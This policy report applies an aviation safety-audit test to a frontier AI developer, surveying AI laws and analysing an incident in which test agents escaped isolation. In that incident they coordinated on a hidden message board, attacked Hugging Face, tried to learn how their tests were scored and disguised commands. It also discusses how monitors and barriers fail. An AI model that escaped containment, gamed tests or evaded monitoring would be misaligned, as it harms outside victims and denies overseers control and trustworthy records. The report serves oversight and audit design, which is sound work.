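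Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether the measures in their frameworks are adequate and whether staff have followed them. In the terms of the aviation test, each company judges the suitability and operation of its own framework. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation of models, with exceptions. Gomez and colleagues explain that its eighth commitment requires a company to make somebody responsible for assurance about its risk management and to ensure that the results reach the board. An internal audit function would be an obvious way to do this, but the Code does not require one.

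California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but the law does not require them to hire any. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons, which gives reviewers part of the change log that SaferAI wanted. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

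SB 53 is stronger than a rule that only requires publication, because a company that ignores its own framework is breaking the law. However, the law doesn't require anyone to check routinely whether companies comply. The state can easily see that a company has a framework, but it will usually need an incident, a whistleblower or the company itself to reveal that the framework isn't being followed. The law may also give developers a reason to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to break.

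A developer can use one document for several laws, even though their requirements differ. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and also covers the EU Code. In a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the EU Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover only information security.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it had not yet applied to any developer by December 2026. Like SB 53, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

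Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The fixed date and outside auditor remove SB 53's main weakness, but the audits' value will still depend on their scope. A review that confirmed only dates and signatures would cover the system's operation without testing whether the safeguards work. California's AB 1405 would create a state register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register may help developers find a reputable auditor, but it does not require them to hire one.

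The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. Signatories pledged to work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator". An evaluator might spend two weeks testing one model, while an auditor might spend a year finding out how the company decides to release it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's agreements plausibly satisfy the accord.

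| Measure | Who checks | Stage that somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer every year; the Commission if it chooses | Suitable and operating, mostly by self-assessment |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, if a breach comes to light | Present; operating only after a suspected breach |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
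| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audit |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator that the developer chooses | None specified |

Lawsuits under older laws can uncover more, but only after harm has occurred. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. If the case reaches trial, lawyers may question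 staff and read internal messages that the company's embedded assessors cannot see.

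## Applying the four stages to a frontier AI developer

SM ICG wrote its test for organisations such as airlines and repair stations, but an evaluator can ask the same four questions about any process that an organisation has to document and run. Three good candidates at a frontier AI developer are isolating models during tests, reporting incidents, and deciding whether to release a model, because a failure in any of these processes could let a dangerous model do harm.

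Published comparisons between AI and aviation tend to be more general. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation as an industry where mandatory disclosure, independent audit and incident reporting make information more dependable. SaferAI's 65 criteria also draw partly on aviation, but SaferAI scores them as percentages, not by stage. The table below is this report's own application of the aviation test, and neither SM ICG nor any regulator has endorsed it.

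| Process and stage | Evidence that would earn the rating | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation: present | A written standard for what each kind of test may connect to, who owns the controls and who can stop a run | Controls that exist only in engineers' settings |
| Isolation: suitable | An assessment that matches this model's abilities and covers every service the tests share | An assessment made for a weaker model |
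| Isolation: operating | Logs of blocked connections; recent escape drills; runs that staff stopped | No drill since the last rebuild; alerts that nobody read |
| Isolation: effective | Strong models try to get out over a long period and fail | A model reaches an outside system before staff act |
| Incident reporting: present | Definitions, deadlines and a named person who tells outsiders | No rule on who must tell an affected organisation |
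| Incident reporting: suitable | Any team can report odd behaviour before knowing its cause | No category for a model that leaves its test |
| Incident reporting: operating | Entries from every team, handled on time | An escape in the computer logs with no incident record |
| Incident reporting: effective | Reports lead managers to change or stop tests | The same kind of event recurs; the victim notices first |
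| Release: present | Written thresholds, a decision-maker and a rule for missing evidence | A promise to "consider" safety |
| Release: suitable | Reviews before internal use and major updates, as well as public launch | Reviews before public launch only |
| Release: operating | Dated test results, recorded objections and a decision made afterwards | Approval before the last result |
| Release: effective | Managers delay or restrict models that tests show to be unsafe | Harm after release that earlier results had pointed to |

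OpenAI is the easiest company to compare with this table because it published a detailed account of a serious failure. Its safety practices are therefore more visible than its competitors', but not necessarily worse.

### Isolation: six weeks of warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. They got out through a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

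OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes how the isolation should have worked. Each test ran in its own container, a walled-off computer environment, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connection separately. OpenAI wrote this description after the breach, so it is good evidence that a design existed but not that staff had a written standard in July. Before the breach, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers cyberattacks among other risks, but an evaluator cannot learn from such a high-level policy which services a test may use.

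The dates in the technical report are more informative than the design.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team saw some of the forbidden access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Responders traced the alert to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
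| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | | Staff brought a rebuilt service online, told the supplier about the flaw and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nobody connected agents to an outside attack until 20 July |

The isolation process was operating in SM ICG's narrow sense. The controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, before the agent found a way around them. Monitoring tools raised alerts, and people investigated.

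It was clearly not effective, and by 5 July it was hard to call suitable. An evaluator who visited on 7 July could have seen from OpenAI's records that agents had already got internet access, which OpenAI's own standard said they should not have. The evaluator would not have needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face. Staff closed the routes that the agents had used, but agents found another about a day after the tests resumed. The supervisors at Buncefield did something similar each time they freed the stuck gauge without learning why it stuck.

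OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. That is a little harsh, because the company did take the service offline and remove its shared login. Staff seem to have treated the July outage as a software flaw, when it was also evidence about what the models would do.

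The tests contributed to the problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be highly persistent. Anyone assessing whether the isolation was suitable would therefore have needed to examine the tasks and the training as well as the barriers.

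It remains unclear who approved the restart on 7 July and whether that person knew about the internet access in May, though an evaluator inside the company could probably find out in an afternoon.

The California Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If a court agreed, that would count against a rating of "operating", but nobody has yet tested the allegation. OpenAI replied, in a statement in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), that it had investigated extensively, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

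### Reporting: who knew, and when

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so incident reporting was present in some form, but its suitability was doubtful. OpenAI concluded afterwards that agents can behave in ways that do not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. A researcher who sees two supposedly isolated agents exchanging notes may not know whether to report it to the security team or the alignment team, or whether to report it at all.

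Information did get lost before it reached leaders. An internal team had seen agents using the message board in late May, and responders saw it again in June. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Reports that don't reach the people who can act on them may satisfy the operating stage, but they fall well short of the effective stage.

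OpenAI told outsiders quickly once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff discovered OpenAI's connection to the attack on 20 July. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. The complaint gives a less favorable account, in which OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. The two companies' messages and the alert logs should show which account is right.

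Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. ITPro mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the later admissions, and the complaint refers to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

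To judge a late notification, an evaluator needs to know when the event happened, when somebody noticed it, when the company recognised it as an incident and when it told the victim. The same month-long delay can have different causes. If nobody noticed the event for a month, the monitoring is weak. If staff noticed it at once but took a month to call it an incident, the incident categories or training need work. If managers knew about the incident for a month and said nothing, better monitoring will not fix the problem.

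On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". An evaluator can rate a framework like this as present as soon as it is published, but can tell whether it is operating only from the dates of later incidents.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number may be damning, but a high count can also result from a thorough search. After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs for misbehaviour. If most of the cases came from that search, staff had missed them when they happened. If staff had logged most of them at the time, the reporting worked but managers kept testing anyway. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about the incidents.

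### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides on a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The process is therefore present. An evaluator could find out how much the advice counts by asking for every case in which leadership rejected it.

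The best public sign that the process is operating is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company did so because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A release process that has never stopped a release is suspect for the same reason as a change process that has approved all 200 of its changes. Holding back a new model also costs a company far more than writing a policy.

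Still, the decision came soon after an attack that had put OpenAI under heavy public and political pressure, so managers might have held the model back whatever the procedure required. An evaluator would want to see the test results, the advisory group's dated recommendation, the threshold that applied, and proof that it was set before the tests. The process worked if the recommendation came first and leadership followed it. If leadership decided first and the advisory group wrote the reasons later, the outcome was cautious but the process contributed little.

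Effectiveness is harder to judge from outside. It depends on what OpenAI changes before it releases the model or a successor, and on whether staff kept using the model internally in the meantime.

A release decision could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework prohibited deploying a model that reached the "High" threshold without adequate safeguards, but it required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" threshold. Such a rule may protect customers, but it does not suit a model that can do harm while it is still in testing.

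In November, OpenAI described a broader process in which a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from internal use to public release. This addresses the gap directly. But OpenAI also writes that it "may" take its conclusions to the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how many the group sees. An evaluator could count the reviews since September and ask how many led OpenAI to send a model back.

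### Whether anyone has checked the repairs

OpenAI's corrective actions are specific enough to inspect. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, places extra barriers around each test, and has its strongest models continually try to escape. When monitoring software flags a serious event, it pages staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An inspector could sample these alerts and check the response times.

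By 23 July, staff had reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of models behind the breach, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down. AI companies, like fuel depots, need to recheck actions that have been marked complete.

OpenAI has released two pieces of evidence about its new monitoring, both reported in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. For the first, it replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

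That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors after studying this incident, so it would be alarming if they had missed it. It is also unclear when the 30 minutes began. By OpenAI's chronology, agents regained internet access about 76 hours before they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. An alert 30 minutes after they regained access would have come more than three days before the breach. The 30 minutes in the replay were probably counted from a later escape, on the night of 9 July, and an evaluator should ask why.

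The September incident is better evidence because nobody staged it. A model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. So the isolation failed again, but the monitoring worked. A single success cannot show how many escapes the monitors miss, and these are the company's own figures.

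Outside checks have mostly covered what the agents did, not whether the repairs work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the non-profit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's software scored their tests. METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's planned repairs and the quality of its own investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not set out to confirm it.

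METR disclosed that it took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR gave readers the same assurance about removals as in its pilot with four developers. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some judgements during editing, but it stood by its findings. An accident investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this worry.

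OpenAI also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings, but those advisers were working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

METR wants future investigations to ask whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root causes, work that The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. OpenAI's embedded assessors should get closer to this, since one of them, Apollo, will see records of flagged behaviour and of how staff intervened, according to ITPro. The assessors had not yet reported by mid-November. Sydney Von Arx, the researcher who criticised the programme's limits, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Access to employees matters most for evaluating incident reporting, because assessors cannot tell from logs whether a researcher was afraid to raise a concern.

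### What carries over from aviation

The strongest argument for using the aviation test is that much of the July failure was organisational. Somebody saw forbidden internet access in May, somebody decided in June that a test could continue, and somebody restarted the tests on 7 July. Each should have left a record with a name and a date, just as replacing a switch at a fuel depot should. An evaluator could have asked for those records without knowing how to train a model, so the "present" and "operating" stages transfer well.

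The later judgements are harder because nobody understands the hazards of frontier AI as well as engineers understand an overflowing tank. Before May, few people would have listed "agents leave notes for one another in a software store" as a hazard. An evaluator cannot confidently rate a control as suitable without knowing which hazards it has to address. For the same reason, a year without incidents may mean only that the dangerous behaviour has not appeared yet, which weakens a rating of effective. Aviation also learned about many of its hazards from accidents, but those lessons carried over to new aircraft because the laws of physics stayed the same.

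AI systems also change within weeks. This mainly weakens the suitable stage, since a barrier that suited one model may not suit the next, but the other ratings also go out of date sooner. The service that OpenAI rebuilt on 6 July had no history to sample, and records from June described a system that no longer existed. A yearly inspection could have missed everything from the first warning in May to the breach in July. SM ICG already asks authorities to reconsider suitability after a significant change, so the method can still work if every new model or rebuilt control counts as one. Inspectors would have to return far more often than they do at an airline.

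There are also very few companies to compare, which makes it difficult to learn whether better ratings lead to fewer incidents. It hardly affects checks on whether a document is present or a process is operating. With four developers, rankings by score and by incident rate would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, and even a real relationship would rarely produce a perfect match. The incident counts are also not comparable, because a company that searched less thoroughly would report fewer incidents.

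A model's behaviour can also depend on the setting in which it runs. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for a public product. A good result in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves in another, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Both problems weaken the effective stage, and they also affect the release decision because managers could follow the procedure exactly and still rely on misleading results.

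The July agents tampered with the evidence, a difficulty that has no real counterpart in aviation. METR estimated that in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, an agent had disguised a command it ran. All the cases it found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its automated graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but an evaluator would need to reconcile them. Tampering weakens even the operating stage when the evidence comes from the model's own transcript, though much less when it comes from minutes, staff messages or network equipment that the model cannot reach.

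Unlike a corroded pipe, AI agents can also search for gaps in a barrier. Suppose a barrier stops 99.9% of the agents that try to get past it, and 1,200 try independently. The chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If that agent can tell the others how it got out, the barrier no longer holds any of them. Test results that would be excellent for a valve could therefore be poor for a barrier around AI agents, and an evaluator should rate isolation as effective only after determined, repeated attempts to defeat it have failed.

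One of SM ICG's rules is poorly suited to AI developers. Under it, an inspector who rates a control as operating but not effective can make only an observation. On 7 July, an inspector would have found isolation and incident reporting in use and producing outputs, and if the inspector had given them that rating, an observation would have been the only option. Agents were back on the internet about a day later. A regulator that uses SM ICG's assessment for AI developers would need the power to stop a developer's test when a control has just failed, even if everyone involved has followed the procedure.
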